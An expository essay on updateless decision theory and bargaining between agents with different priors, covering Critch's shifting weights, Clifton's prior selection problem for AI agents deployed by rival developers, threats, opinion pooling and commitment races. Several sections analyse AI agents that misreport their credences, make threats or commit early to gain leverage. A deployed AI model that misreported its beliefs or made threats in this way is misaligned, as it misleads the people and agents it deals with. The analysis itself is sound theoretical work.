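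In a world without ice, the program first headed for Bob's goal. By the ninth frame, after eight successful moves, it had turned towards Alice's goal. Bob gives a successful move a probability of 0.8 and Alice gives it 1, so eight successes reduced Bob's weight relative to Alice's to 0.8⁸, or about a sixth, of its initial value. In an icy world, the first move failed. Alice had given this a probability of zero, so her weight fell permanently to zero and the program went to Bob's goal.

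Desai and colleagues also examined how the agreement looks to the owner who is losing. From each position the program reached, they ran 100 simulations of the world as that owner believed it to be. Bob's expected reward stayed high until the ninth frame and then fell sharply, while Alice's collapsed after the first slip. They considered this a danger because an owner who no longer expects anything from the agreement may want to leave it.

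The simulation confirms the mathematics, but it had no real owners who could back out of the agreement. An updateful owner probably would. An updateless Bob who sees a red cake still judges the agreement by his prior, under which it is worth 27, so he has a reason to keep it, provided that Alice would not have agreed with someone who was going to back out. An updateless agent has the same reason to pay Omega.

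### Bargaining over weights is bargaining over a prior

The theorem becomes simpler when both agents always get the same payoff. Suppose Alice and Bob consider only joint policies that give both of them U(*E*) in every history *E* of the world. The weighted sum is then

*w* Σ P_A(*E*) U(*E*) + (1 − *w*) Σ P_B(*E*) U(*E*) = Σ [*w* P_A(*E*) + (1 − *w*) P_B(*E*)] U(*E*),

where each probability is the one that the history would have under the joint policy. This is McAllister's formula for a single updateless agent whose prior is the average of the two priors, weighted by *w* and 1 − *w*. Among policies of this kind, choosing the weights is the same as choosing a common prior to act on. Neither agent has to believe the mixed prior.

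Suppose Ann and Ben, whose priors for the stranger's cooperation were 2/3 and 1/2, need the stranger's help to catch a stag. If they hunt the stag, they get 4 each if he stays at his post and nothing if he leaves it. If they hunt hares instead, they get 3 each. The stag is therefore the better choice only if the probability that he cooperates is above 3/4. With equal weights, the mixed prior is 7/12. One favourable sign, twice as likely from a cooperator, raises it to 14/19, or about 74%, so they hunt hares. If Ann's weight were above 0.6, they would hunt the stag after the same sign.

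Shifting the weights gives the same answer. Ann thought the favourable sign slightly more likely than Ben did, so their weights move from 1/2 each to 10/19 for Ann and 9/19 for Ben. Averaging their revised probabilities of 4/5 and 2/3 with these weights gives 14/19. More evidence does not always move all the weight to one agent. If Ann and Ben are unsure whether the signs are reliable, as in the simplified version of Acemoglu and colleagues' model, even the endless record leaves the weights at 10/19 and 9/19. Both come to predict future signs equally well, and the weights then stop shifting.

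### Repairing the pledge game

In the pledge game, each agent can pay 1 in Red, and each gets 10 in Green if both would have paid in Red. Critch's rule for shifting the weights does not cover this game, because his proof assumes that an agent can choose its action after each observation separately. Critch listed this as a limitation and noted that a machine that others can copy or simulate may face Omega-type puzzles. The weighted sum does not require separate choices, because the polygon argument works for any set of joint policies. The agents have to apply the weights to whole policies before either sees a colour.

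Any mixture of the optimist's prior for Green (0.5) and the pessimist's (0.1) is at least 0.1, which is above the 1/11 threshold at which joint payment becomes worthwhile. Every choice of weights therefore leads to both agents paying, which each already preferred to both refusing. An agreement that binds both removes the pessimist's doubt about its partner.

If a sceptic whose prior for Green is 0.05 replaces the pessimist, and the optimist's weight is *w*, the mixed prior for Green is 0.05 + 0.45*w*. This exceeds 1/11 when *w* exceeds 1/11 (the two fractions are the same by coincidence), so equal weights strongly favour the policy in which both pay. That policy is Pareto-optimal among those that treat both agents alike, but the sceptic expects −0.95 + 0.5 = −0.45 from it and would rather refuse.

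The agents can do better by splitting the payments unequally. If the optimist covers both payments in Red, it expects −2 × 0.5 + 10 × 0.5 = 4. The sceptic loses nothing in Red and expects 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, so both now prefer the agreement to refusing. The sceptic expects to gain whenever the optimist covers more than about 0.47 of the sceptic's payment.

If the agents can move money freely, both can expect to gain more. The sceptic thinks Green is very unlikely, so it would give up its 10 there for 4 more in Red.

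| Joint policy | The optimist expects | The sceptic expects |
|---|---|---|
| Both refuse | 0 | 0 |
| Each pays its own cost | 4.5 | −0.45 |
| The optimist covers both costs | 4 | 0.5 |
| The optimist covers both costs and buys the sceptic's 10 in Green for 4 in Red | 7 | 3.8 |

The last row adds a plain bet on the colour, like the bet on the cake. As long as the sceptic values money in Red more than the optimist does, and the optimist values money in Green more, there is another bet that both would like. A Pareto-optimal policy has to include every such bet, up to the limit of what the agents own. The mixed prior doesn't apply to these policies because the agents' payoffs now differ, so each agent's payoff has to be evaluated with that agent's own prior.

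### Betting influence

Critch described the shifting weights as bets. In *Superrational Agents Kelly Bet Influence!* (2021), Abram Demski later imagined a coalition of agents who somehow solve their bargaining problems and settle on a Pareto-optimal joint policy. He noticed that these agents bet their weight the way followers of the Kelly criterion bet money.

Under the Kelly criterion, a bettor who has probability *p* of winning and would get back *r* times the stake should bet the fraction (*p* − 1/*r*)/(1 − 1/*r*) of their money. This has the same result as dividing all the money between the outcomes in proportion to one's beliefs. Suppose Alice and Bob have 50 coins each before they see the cake. Alice puts 45 on red and 5 on green, and Bob does the reverse. If the cake is red, the 100 coins are split in proportion to the stakes on red, so Alice gets 90 and Bob gets 10. Their weights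 in the theorem moved to 0.9 and 0.1 in the same way. If they had each bet only half the fraction given by the formula, they would have ended with 70 and 30, which would have been the wrong weights for the next decision.

This puzzled Demski, because the usual justification for the Kelly criterion is that each doubling of one's money is worth the same, and influence over a joint policy doesn't work that way. A small change in an agent's weight often has no effect on what the coalition does, but at a tipping point it has a large effect. A selfish agent should therefore care a lot about bets near a tipping point and ignore the rest, yet the agents in Critch's theorem follow one simple formula for every bet. Demski concluded that they must be betting altruistically, for the good of the coalition.

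A reader objected that ordinary self-interest explains the bets. In the cake example, even if half a cake were worth more than 20, Alice and Bob would each prefer the bet to an even split as long as half was worth less than 27. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1 after a red cake, the robot also stops giving Alice everything at exactly 27. The formula therefore produces only bets that both would choose out of self-interest. The weight that Bob keeps after losing reflects how badly he was willing to do in a world that he thought unlikely. Bets that don't shift the weights enough to change the robot's choice do no harm.

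Demski agreed that he had been confused, since everyone would selfishly consent to a bet that improves things for all of them. His concession applies to moving from a worse joint policy to one that both agents prefer, but not to choosing among Pareto-optimal policies, where one agent can gain only if the other loses.

### Agreement for contradictory reasons

Alice and Bob both want the bet on the cake only because they have contradictory beliefs about its colour. Philippe Mongin (2016) called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. He argued against the Pareto principle, by which society should prefer whatever all its members prefer, because the principle treats people who agree on a choice for opposite reasons the same as people who also agree on the reasons.

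*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) illustrates the objection with a duel. Two gentlemen can fight or back down. Each values winning at 1, backing down at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at −5. If each is 85% sure that he will win, each expects 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.1 from the duel, so both want to fight. Under Critch's theorem, a joint policy would include the duel, just as it includes the bet on the cake. Yet if the two men agreed on the probabilities, they could not both want to fight, because each needs a chance of winning above 5/6.

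Gilboa and colleagues proposed that society need respect a unanimous judgement between options only when everybody agrees on the probabilities of their outcomes. They proved that a society which maximises expected utility meets this condition exactly when its utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities and its prior is a weighted sum of their priors. A society that averages the duellists' beliefs gives each an even chance of dying and an expected utility of −2, so it would not favour the duel. It would also halve the cake, since the bet is worth only 15 to each owner when each colour has probability 1/2.

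Earlier theorists had shown that a society with one prior and one utility function can't respect all unanimous preferences unless it follows a single member. Critch's robot respects them, but the earlier result doesn't apply to it because its goal depends on the hidden coin. Critch remarked that the coin links how the world is to what one ought to want, a link many philosophers would regard as a mistake.

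The objection is weakest when both agents always get the same payoff. Gilboa and colleagues found unanimity more convincing when people share the same tastes. In that case, their society would judge by an average of its members' priors, as the agents in the stranger example do. The dispute is about bets and side payments, where the agents gain in different worlds.

*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) proposes a test that separates bets from useful trades between people with different beliefs. An agreement passes if everyone prefers it under their own beliefs and there is also a single belief under which everyone would prefer it. In the paper's example of an agreement that passes, an inventor is 90% sure that her company will succeed, and an investor who puts the chance at 30% supplies $1 million for half the profits. Both would still want the deal if the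 investor also put the chance at 90%, because its purpose is to share risk.

The bet on the cake fails the test because no shared probability of red would make both agents prefer it to an even split. Alice would prefer it only if red were more than 2/3 likely, and Bob only if red were less than 1/3 likely. The repaired pledge game passes because, at any shared probability of Green above 1/6, both agents would gain, even with the optimist covering both costs.

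The further bet, in which the sceptic sells its 10 in Green, is harder to classify. It fails the test when compared with the repaired pledge, because whatever one agent gains the other loses. But the whole package passes when compared with refusing, since both agents would prefer it at any shared probability of Green between 3/13 and 1. An agent could therefore get a bet past the test by combining it with a useful trade.

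*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* also acknowledges a view of probability on which the objection fails. On that view, a probability is only part of a mathematical description of what someone would choose, not a belief that could be mistaken. Betting on the price of oil is then no different from trading an apple for a banana. Dai's reading of a prior as a measure of care has the same consequence. An optimist who cares more about Green can buy Green money with Red money without either side being wrong. A comment on Demski's post likewise describes the bets as trades of influence between the futures that different members care about.

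Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler reject this view partly because economists treat tastes as stable and let probabilities change with new information. This reason carries less weight for updateless agents, whose priors don't change either. But the objection should trouble an updateless agent that regards its prior as a guess about the world. The three economists also asked whether their argument should make people trust their own probabilities less, and answered "Perhaps so."

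Society could also be more cautious than any of its members. *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* (2016) describes a society that keeps a set of averaged priors and judges each option by the prior under which the option does worst. If the set ran from 0.05 to 0.5 and society counted both agents' payoffs equally, it would reject the pledge, whose worst-case expected payoff is −0.45 each. It would also reject the repaired version, because moving the cost from one agent to the other doesn't change the total. That would rule out a deal that both agents want and that passes the no-betting test.

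Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler argued that society should not use the duellists' agreement to justify the duel, but they did not claim that the duel should not take place. Two agents with nobody above them need no such justification, and Critch's theorem is about what they would accept. Critch did not regard it as a recommendation. He told Filan (2020), in an interview for a podcast on AI safety, that he thought many bad outcomes could follow from it, because people whose beliefs are wrong will agree to something that looks excellent to them and then lose repeatedly. Filan pointed out that the stock market also rewards people who predict well, and that most people seem to live with this. Critch replied that some have protested, as Occupy Wall Street did. He studied Pareto-optimal policies because a worse plan might needlessly give one side less than it could get by walking away, and he wanted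 countries to share control of powerful AI systems instead of fighting over them.

### What the agents must already know and settle

Critch assumed that Alice and Bob have common knowledge of each other's beliefs, and that neither wants to revise their own any further in response. By Aumann's theorem, they can still disagree only if their priors differ. If Bob had instead looked into the kitchen, his eagerness to bet on green would be evidence for green, and Alice should reconsider before signing. Critch suggested that in such cases she might give up some of her weight in exchange for Bob's information, but he left the terms to later work.

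In the interview with Filan, Critch doubted that people ever quite reach common knowledge of a disagreement. Two people who argue about whether a policy will cause distress may find that they mean different things by "distress". In his experience, people who keep talking always discover some confusion or difference in information. He was criticising Aumann's theorem, but his own theorem requires the same kind of common knowledge. Such knowledge would be even harder to reach for updateless agents who never communicate, since each would have to work out the other's prior by reasoning alone.

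Even with common knowledge, the theorem leaves the starting weights open. The robot's best policy for the cake depends on Alice's starting weight as follows:

| Alice's starting weight | Red cake | Green cake | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 18/19 | all to Alice | all to Alice | 30 | 0 |
| 9/11 to 18/19 | all to Alice | halved | 29 | 18 |
| 2/11 to 9/11 | all to Alice | all to Bob | 27 | 27 |
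| 1/19 to 2/11 | halved | all to Bob | 18 | 29 |
| below 1/19 | all to Bob | all to Bob | 0 | 30 |

All five policies are Pareto-optimal, including the two that leave one owner with nothing. What each owner could get without the robot narrows the choice. If either of them could insist on an even split, worth 20, only the middle row would satisfy both. They could also toss a coin between two neighbouring rows, and a fair coin between the second and third, for example, gives Alice 28 and Bob 22.5. No choice of weights singles out that outcome, because at a weight of 9/11 both policies and every mixture of them score the same. Critch listed outside options and the choice of a particular point among his unsolved problems. He also noted that agents might exaggerate their alternatives or misreport their beliefs to get a better deal, which the next section discusses.

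The weights also mean little until the agents fix the units of their payoffs. If Alice multiplied all her payoffs by ten, the same weights would favour her ten times as much. If the joint policies give both agents the same payoffs, this problem does not arise and the agents only have to choose a mixed prior.

That choice can fail the way the stag hunt did. Suppose Ann and Ben can't talk before the hunt with the stranger, but both know the theorem and each other's priors, and each intends to act on the mixed prior. Ann thinks her fair weight is 0.7 because she has more experience with strangers. Ben assumes equal weights. After one favourable sign, Ann's mixed probability is about 76% and Ben's is about 74%. Ann goes to her post and Ben goes after a hare, so the hunt fails and Ann gets nothing.

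## Agreeing on a prior before the game

Ann and Ben went to different places in that last hunt because each had picked the weights alone. Either choice would have worked if both had used it, since they would then have hunted the stag together or taken hares together. Likewise, if many priors are reasonable, an agent can't tell which one its partner started from by choosing its own more carefully, so agents who want a common prior have to choose it together.

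### The prior selection problem

Jesse Clifton called this the prior selection problem in his 2020 post *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*. He considers several AI developers, whom he calls principals, who each build an agent and deploy it to act on their behalf from then on. The agents will have private information, for instance about their own payoffs or technology, and Harsanyi's method for such games needs a common prior over what that information might be. Clifton sees no reason why agents from different principals would share a prior, or even know each other's priors, unless the principals arranged it.

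Clifton argues that an agent with limited computing power may be able to change its prior without evidence, even though a prior is a belief. Such an agent may have many reasonable priors to choose from, especially if its "beliefs" are some complicated property of a neural network. Evidence is also unlikely to make the agents' beliefs agree, because an agent's private information is hard to learn by watching it.

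Agreeing on what is fair doesn't solve the problem. Clifton's example is an unequal version of the game in which two players can each yield or stand firm. If the players take turns yielding, the first averages 1.75 a round and the second 0.5. If the first yields twelve times for every seven times the second does, each averages about 0.9. Either arrangement could be considered fair, and two agents trained on different ones would sometimes both stand firm. Even if their principals agreed on one arrangement, that would settle only how to rank outcomes. The agents would still have to estimate how likely each outcome is, and could do so from different priors.

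### A threat that goes wrong

In Clifton's main example, a threatener demands resources from a target and threatens to do something terrible if the target refuses. The threatener may have bound itself to carry out the threat, or it may be bluffing. Suppose the target loses 30 by giving in and 100 if the threatener carries out the threat. The expected loss from refusing is then 100 times the target's credence that the threatener is committed, so the target gives in if that credence is above 0.3. A threatener that can commit does so only if it expects the target to give in, so it must think the target's credence is above 0.3.

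| Threatener's estimate of the target's credence | Target's actual credence | Result | Cost to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | threat made, target gives in | 30 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | threat made, refused and executed | 100 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | no threat, although it would have worked | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | no threat | 0 |

The threat is executed only in the second row, where the threatener's estimate is above 0.3 and the target's credence is below it. Clifton treats this as the worst outcome for both sides. If both agents used the same prior, and the threatener knew it, the estimate would equal the credence and this outcome could not occur. But the target could still lose 30 under a common prior. The threatener wants the shared credence to be above 0.3 and the target wants it to be below, so they have opposite interests in which prior they share.

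Clifton's target decides when the threat arrives. An updateless target chooses a policy beforehand, and its policy may affect whether anyone threatens it. Suppose it gives probability *s* to facing a threatener that can foresee its policy and threatens only targets that would give in, and probability 1 − *s* to facing one that is already committed and threatens anyone. Giving in loses 30 either way, while refusing has an expected loss of 100 × (1 − *s*), so refusing is better when *s* is above 0.7. The threshold now applies to a different belief, but misjudging that belief is just as harmful. If a committed threatener assumes that the target's *s* is 0.6 when it is 0.8, it makes a threat that the target refuses.

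### Building a shared prior

The principals could avoid the problem by building one agent together, or by jointly designing all their agents. Clifton also suggests the less demanding option of agreeing only on how the agents will form a common prior in high-stakes encounters.

One way to agree on a prior is to give both agents the same function from public data to a credence. If both have seen the same data, they compute the same credence, and the threatener commits exactly when the target would give in. The agents don't report anything, so they can't misreport, but they can try to influence the data. A threatener could raise the credence by publicly carrying out a few threats that do it little harm. The principals also have to choose the function, and a principal that expects its agent to be threatened has a reason to argue for one that gives low credences, whatever it believes.

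Alternatively, the principals could agree on a measure of how well a credence fits the data, and have the agents use the credence that fits best. This gives them more freedom in designing their agents. Suppose the threatener has made ten threats in public and carried out four. If the measure is squared error, the best-fitting credence is 0.4, and the target gives in. If it is absolute error, the best fit is 0, because most of the threats were bluffs. Statisticians have good reasons to prefer squared error for probabilities, but the principals would still have to agree on which threats to count. If they use the record of comparable agents, which have carried out twenty of a hundred threats, squared error gives 0.2. Each side also has an incentive to reveal its record selectively. A threatener that kept three of its six bluffs secret would raise its number from 0.4 to 4/7 without lying.

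The agents could instead state their credences and average them. Suppose the threatener states a credence of 0.6 that a threatener is committed, and the target states 0.1. A linear pool takes the ordinary average, 0.35, so the target gives in. A logarithmic pool multiplies the two probabilities for each possibility, takes the square root and rescales the results to add up to 1. This gives √(0.6 × 0.1) ≈ 0.245 for a committed threatener and √(0.4 × 0.9) = 0.6 for a bluffer. The pooled credence is then 0.245/0.845, about 0.29, and the threatener makes no threat.

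The two pools also respond differently to evidence. Suppose both agents see a sign that is three-quarters as likely from a committed threatener as from a bluffer.

| | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| Before the sign | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Pool first, then update on the sign | 0.288 | 0.234 |
| Update on the sign first, then pool | 0.303 | 0.234 |

With the linear pool, the order decides whether the target gives in, so the agents would also have to agree on when to pool. Critch's shifting weights would remove this difference, but a fixed half-and-half average does not. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, argue that linear pooling can be justified as a procedure but not as a way of reaching well-founded beliefs. They think logarithmic pooling, which they call geometric, and multiplicative pooling can be justified in the second way. Logarithmic pooling suits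 people who interpret the same information differently, as agents with different priors do, while multiplicative pooling suits people who each have separate evidence. If the threatener and the target had both started from even odds and learned different things, they should multiply their odds of 3/2 and 1/9, which would give a credence of 1/7.

### Why agents would misreport their credences

Clifton warns that a target would understate its credence that the threatener is committed. The threatener would overstate it. Under a linear pool with equal weights, the target states 0 and the threatener states 1, so the pooled credence is 1/2 whatever they believe. The target therefore always gives in, and a target that foresaw this would not agree to the pool. With unequal weights, the pooled credence is the threatener's weight. Under the logarithmic pool, a stated credence very close to 0 pulls the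 result towards 0 unless the other side's is equally close to 1, so each side would try to state a more extreme number than the other.

*Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* (Chambers, Echenique and Hayashi, 2024) shows that even agents with the same payoffs would misreport their beliefs. In its example, two people jointly own one unit of wealth and divide it between two assets, one that pays only in the first of two possible states and one that pays only in the second. Both people have logarithmic utility in the group's wealth, so the best share to put in the first asset is the probability of the first state. The group uses the average of the probabilities they state. Each person knows what the other believes, and neither wants to revise their own belief.

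Suppose Ann's probability for the first state is 0.95 and Ben's is 0.65. If both state their beliefs honestly, the average is 0.8, which Ben thinks is too high. He lowers his figure, Ann raises hers, and this continues until Ann reaches 1. Ben then states 0.3, which brings the average to exactly 0.65. With two people, the result is the median of their beliefs and 1/2. With *n* people, it is the median of their beliefs and the *n* − 1 numbers 1/*n*, 2/*n*, …, (*n* − 1)/*n*.

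The same thing can happen in the hunt with the stranger, where the threshold for hunting the stag is 3/4. If Ann is at 0.95 and Ben at 0.65, they would hunt the stag if they averaged their honest probabilities. Ben thinks this is a mistake, so he states a probability below 1/2. Ann cannot bring the average above 3/4 whatever she states, so they hunt hares. Ben lies out of concern for both of them, because he is sure that Ann's prior is wrong.

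They could remove the reason to lie by agreeing from the start to use the median of their two statements and 1/2. If both are honest, the result is again 0.65. Ben gets the result he wants, and Ann can't raise it because any number above 0.65 leaves the median unchanged. If they had used 0.8 instead of 1/2, the median would have been 0.8 and they would have hunted the stag, so the choice of fixed number partly determines the prior.

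This method works only when there are two possibilities. In *Fairness and Strategy-Proofness in Automated Market Makers*, Feys (2026) studies how the people who fund an automated currency exchange could vote on its pricing formula, and shows that his result also applies to pooling probabilities. He assumes that people want the pooled probabilities to be as close as possible to their own, on a particular measure of distance. He considers pools that treat everyone alike, change smoothly, and give the same result whether evidence arrives before or after pooling. With three or more possibilities, as in a prior over everything the world might be, someone can always gain from misreporting in any such pool.

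Taking the median doesn't give the threatener a reason to report its credence honestly either, because it wants the highest number it can get, not the one closest to its belief. It would state 1, the target would state 0, and the median would be the fixed number. The agents would have a common prior, but they could have agreed on that number without asking for credences.

### Agents who model the game differently

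In a footnote to the 2020 post, Clifton points out that agents may disagree about more than probabilities and may even think they are playing different games. Clifton's *Collaborative game specification* (2021) has agents state their models of the game and combine them into one.

His example is another game of yielding or standing firm, in which each player observes the payoffs with a random error. Each player plays its part in whichever of the two equilibria has the higher total payoff according to its own observation. The errors are independent and equally likely to favour either equilibrium, so the players choose different equilibria half the time. In half of these cases, or a quarter of all games, both stand firm and get the worst outcome.

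Suppose the first player's reading favours its own preferred equilibrium by 0.3, and the second player's favours the opposite one by 0.1. Both would stand firm. If they average their readings, the result favours the first player by 0.1, so the second yields. But the second player could claim that its reading favoured it by 0.5. The average would then favour the second player by 0.1, and the first would yield. Clifton's agents discourage this by refusing to combine models if the two statements differ by more than a set amount. They then play by their own readings, and sometimes both stand firm. He concludes that agents who can't verify each other's statements will sometimes fail to agree on a model, because they must sometimes refuse to keep each other honest. If they could verify parts of each other's models, they would need to refuse less.

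Agreeing on a model can also be dangerous if the model is wrong. In Clifton's example, two agents who underestimate the chance of falsely detecting a nuclear launch might place their weapons on sensitive triggers because they think a launch will almost certainly never happen. Clifton acknowledges that the prior selection problem remains. His principals decide how their agents will negotiate by training them in many simulated games, and his analysis assumes that they all draw these games from the same distribution. The principals would first have to agree on this distribution, which is their common prior.

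### Is the real problem not knowing the partner?

Rohin Shah summarised Clifton's 2020 post in the Alignment Newsletter. He agreed that the problems were hard but preferred to describe them differently. In his view, the best thing for an agent to do depends strongly on who its partner is, which the agent may not know. In the discussion under the post, he argued that the prior selection problem is part of this larger problem. He said that if everything is deterministic, no threat will be executed as long as one agent knows its partner. The threat example supports this, because a threatener that knew the target's credence was 0.1 would not make the threat, even if its own prior was quite different.

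Shah also thought that describing the problem in terms of priors and equilibria would encourage solutions that depend on optimal agents and fail in real situations. The one advantage he saw was that it might persuade people who think Bayesian reasoning will make the problem go away. Clifton replied that this was a major benefit he had in mind, and that principals who design agents can coordinate so that the agents do know their partners. Shah answered that principals who could do that might as well deploy a single agent.

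Michael Dennis disagreed. He thought people might want many agents, for instance to avoid having a single point of failure or giving one principal too much power. He also thought principals might be able to agree on far fewer things than their agents would encounter. An agent could then know quite a bit about its partner and still fail to coordinate with it. Dennis distinguished coordinating on a prior from coping when this fails, and thought that which is easier depends on the situation.

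They also disagreed about whether two agents can have complete beliefs about each other. Shah objected that if Ann has a complete belief about Ben, and Ben's beliefs are partly about Ann, then Ann has a complete belief about herself, which is usually impossible. Dennis replied that game theorists avoid this problem by giving all the players beliefs about the same set of possible worlds, each of which includes every player's memory. The players then need to agree only on what is possible, not on how likely it is. A common prior collapses much of the hierarchy of beliefs about beliefs, while without one the hierarchy is infinite but each level is still well defined.

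Shah's account fits the threat example better than it fits the pledge game. An optimist that knew it was facing the sceptic would refuse and avoid losing 1 in Red, but both would still miss the agreement in which the optimist compensates the sceptic for its loss. They would need a joint policy to secure the gains from that agreement.

### Each agent judges the proposal by its own prior

An updateless agent can act on a common prior without believing it. For example, agents with identical payoffs could all act on a mixture of their priors. An agent will act on a common prior if, by its own prior, that policy has a higher expected value than acting without one. The threat example shows what happens when payoffs conflict.

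Suppose the threatener gains 30 if the target gives in and loses 50 if it has to carry out the threat, while the target loses 30 if it gives in and 100 if the threat is carried out. The threatener thinks the target will give in with probability 0.7, so it expects 0.7 × 30 − 0.3 × 50 = 6 from threatening. The target thinks the threatener is committed with probability 0.1, so it plans to refuse and expects to lose 0.1 × 100 = 10. Now suppose they can use a procedure for setting a common prior, such as one of Clifton's, and both think it will set the probability that the threatener is committed above 0.3 with probability *q*. If it does, the threatener will make the threat and the target will give in. If it doesn't, there will be no threat. The threatener expects to gain 30*q* from the procedure and the target expects to lose 30*q*, so both prefer the procedure if *q* is between 0.2 and 1/3.

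If the threatener instead thought the target would give in with probability 0.95, it would expect 26 from threatening. It would then accept the procedure only if *q* were above about 0.87, a value the target would never accept. The target will in fact refuse, so the threatener would carry out its threat and both would do worse than under any procedure.

An updateless agent may find the procedure easier to accept, because it can compare policies from before it knew whether it would be the threatener or the target. Suppose its prior makes the two roles equally likely, and it has the expectations above in each. Without a procedure it expects ½ × 6 − ½ × 10 = −2. With one, it expects ½ × 30*q* − ½ × 30*q* = 0, so it accepts any *q*. It will also keep to the procedure after learning that it is the target, just as it pays Omega after seeing heads. But if it expects 26 as a threatener, it expects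 8 overall without a procedure, so it declines.

So whether the agents accept a common prior depends on the priors they already have. They may also disagree about *q*. If the threatener expects 0.9 and the target expects 0.1, both will be eager to accept, but for contradictory reasons. They could first agree on a common prior about what the procedure will produce, but each would judge that proposal by its own prior too. This regress is harmless if, at some stage, both agents prefer the same option by their own priors and can tell each other so. Agents who cannot communicate have to guess which of several acceptable procedures the other will use, and they can fail to coordinate, as Ann and Ben did.

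Clifton places this stage before the agents are deployed, when the principals can still meet and negotiate. He does not say how the agents should decide whether an encounter calls for the procedure. He speculates that a threatener might agree to use it if it thought its threat was likely enough to be refused otherwise, and leaves a principled answer to later research.

### A single agent's prior as a bargain

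So far, each agent has come to the negotiation with its prior already set. In 2024 Abram Demski described a suggestion, which he credited to Scott Garrabrant and a contributor known as Diffractor, that an agent's prior could itself be the result of a bargain. The agent divides its prior into hypotheses about the world and treats each as if it were a party with its own interests. It then chooses, by its own calculation, a policy that these parties could all have agreed on.

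Demski's example of a bargaining rule is John Nash's. The parties choose the option with the largest product of their gains over a fallback, which is what each would get without an agreement. For Alice and Bob's cake, the fallback might be an even split worth 20 to each. Betting on the colour is worth 27 to each, so the product is 7 × 7 = 49. The mixture that gives them 28 and 22.5 has a product of 8 × 2.5 = 20, so they choose the bet under Nash's rule. The rule also avoids the problem of units, because multiplying Alice's payoffs by ten multiplies every product by ten and leaves the ranking unchanged.

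When the parties are hypotheses, the rule can give a different answer from ordinary updateless choice. In the counterfactual mugging, paying loses $100 under the heads hypothesis and gains nothing, so that hypothesis would not agree to it, even though the agent's prior favours paying. Demski acknowledged this and imagined that paying might be part of a larger deal. For example, suppose Omega also makes the reverse offer, asking for $100 if the coin lands tails and, if it lands heads, giving $1,000 to agents who would have paid on tails. Paying in both cases then gains $900 under each hypothesis, so both would agree to it.

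Demski gave a concrete example of the idea in *Geometric UDT* (2025), where UDT stands for updateless decision theory. A very powerful machine is meant to learn what people value, and it starts with even odds on puppies and rainbows. Filling a world with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. If each hypothesis assigns value only to what happens in its own world, an updateless machine does best by finding out which hypothesis is true and acting on it, which is worth 95 on average.

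The result changes if the utility function under each hypothesis also counts what the machine would have done in the other world. Diffractor calls such hypotheses "nosy neighbors". Making rainbows in both worlds is then worth 200 if people value rainbows and 0 if they value puppies, which averages to 100. Making what people value in each world still averages 95. An updateless machine would therefore make rainbows even after learning that people value puppies.

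Demski proposes using the updateful policy as the fallback. This gives 90 to the puppy hypothesis and 100 to the rainbow hypothesis. In this example, any policy that gives one hypothesis more gives the other less, so no deal is possible and the machine keeps the fallback. An updateless agent could choose the same policy if its prior weighted the puppy hypothesis at 10/19 instead of 1/2, because all these policies would then be equally good. Demski calls the agent's original prior its honest prior and the one that justifies the bargain its fair prior.

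A commenter objected that if it doesn't matter under either hypothesis which world is real, the machine should make rainbows, since they are easier to produce. Demski agreed that this would be right if the even odds described what people care about. But he was thinking of people who have definite values, don't know what they are, and would want to be sure that the machine didn't ignore those values. The disagreement is close to the question of whether a prior measures care or belief, and the bargain is easier to justify if it measures belief.

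The proposal also has a weakness, which Demski himself pointed out. If two hypotheses have exactly opposite interests, any gain for one is a loss for the other, so the product of gains can never be above zero. One such pair blocks every deal, and a broad prior probably contains many. He suggested requiring agreement only from a large enough coalition of hypotheses.

Two agents would also have to divide their priors into hypotheses in the same way. Suppose a deal produces a surplus of 12 to share between two hypotheses. Nash's rule gives each 6. If another agent with the same honest prior counts the first hypothesis as two identical ones with the same interests, the rule maximises *a* × *a* × *b*, where *a* is the first hypothesis's share and *b* is the second's, and gives them 8 and 4. *Geometric UDT* gives a version that weights each hypothesis by its probability, which restores the even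 split in this case. Without the weights, the agents would act on different fair priors although they began with the same honest one.

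## Changing the prior later, and the pressure to commit early

Agents could put off bargaining over a prior until they have learned about the world and each other, and fix a policy once the evidence has brought their beliefs together. This would sometimes work. After ten signs, Ann and Ben almost agreed about the stranger, so if they had gone updateless then, both would have hunted the stag with him. But evidence does not always bring beliefs together, as Acemoglu and colleagues showed, and an agent that learns first also gives something up.

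### What an agent gives up by learning

Martín Soto explains the loss with a counterfactual mugging that uses arithmetic instead of a coin. Suppose Omega asks for $100 if the trillionth digit of π is even. If the digit is odd, Omega pays $1,000 to anyone who would have handed over the $100. An agent that has not worked out the digit gives each case a probability of 1/2 and expects $450 from paying, as it did with the coin. An agent refuses to pay if it has found that the digit is even and revised its prior to match. An agent that expects such an offer therefore has a reason not to include the digit in its prior.

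But the digit might be useful elsewhere, for instance if a quiz-show host asks for it. An agent that knew it would meet only Omega and the host could plan to use the digit with the host and ignore it with Omega. Real agents don't know which situations they will meet or which facts will matter, so they have to decide in advance, and roughly, which kinds of information to let affect their actions.

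Soto argues that an agent can't avoid the problem by learning everything first and then choosing what to use, because the same problem arises for that choice. If the choice depends on what the agent has learned, an agent that knows the digit is even will choose to use that fact and will refuse to pay. If it doesn't, the agent made the choice beforehand, based on its prior. Two agents with different priors may then choose differently, so that one ignores a fact the other acts on.

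### The commitment race

Information about other agents raises the same difficulty. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and each can swerve or drive straight. Suppose each driver loses 10 in a crash, loses 1 if he swerves while the other drives straight, and loses nothing if he drives straight while the other swerves. If a driver is known to swerve whenever he has to, the other can safely drive straight, but a driver who visibly throws out his steering wheel forces the other to swerve.

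Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argued that this puts pressure on all agents who choose only by the expected consequences of their actions and ignore how a situation came about. Such agents make threats when they expect the victim to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves. Each therefore does better by committing before it learns what the other has committed to. Each agent learns about the other at its own pace, and "before" refers to how much it has learned when it chooses, not to clock time. Kokotajlo compared going updateless to making many commitments at once, so the pressure to commit early is also a pressure to go updateless early.

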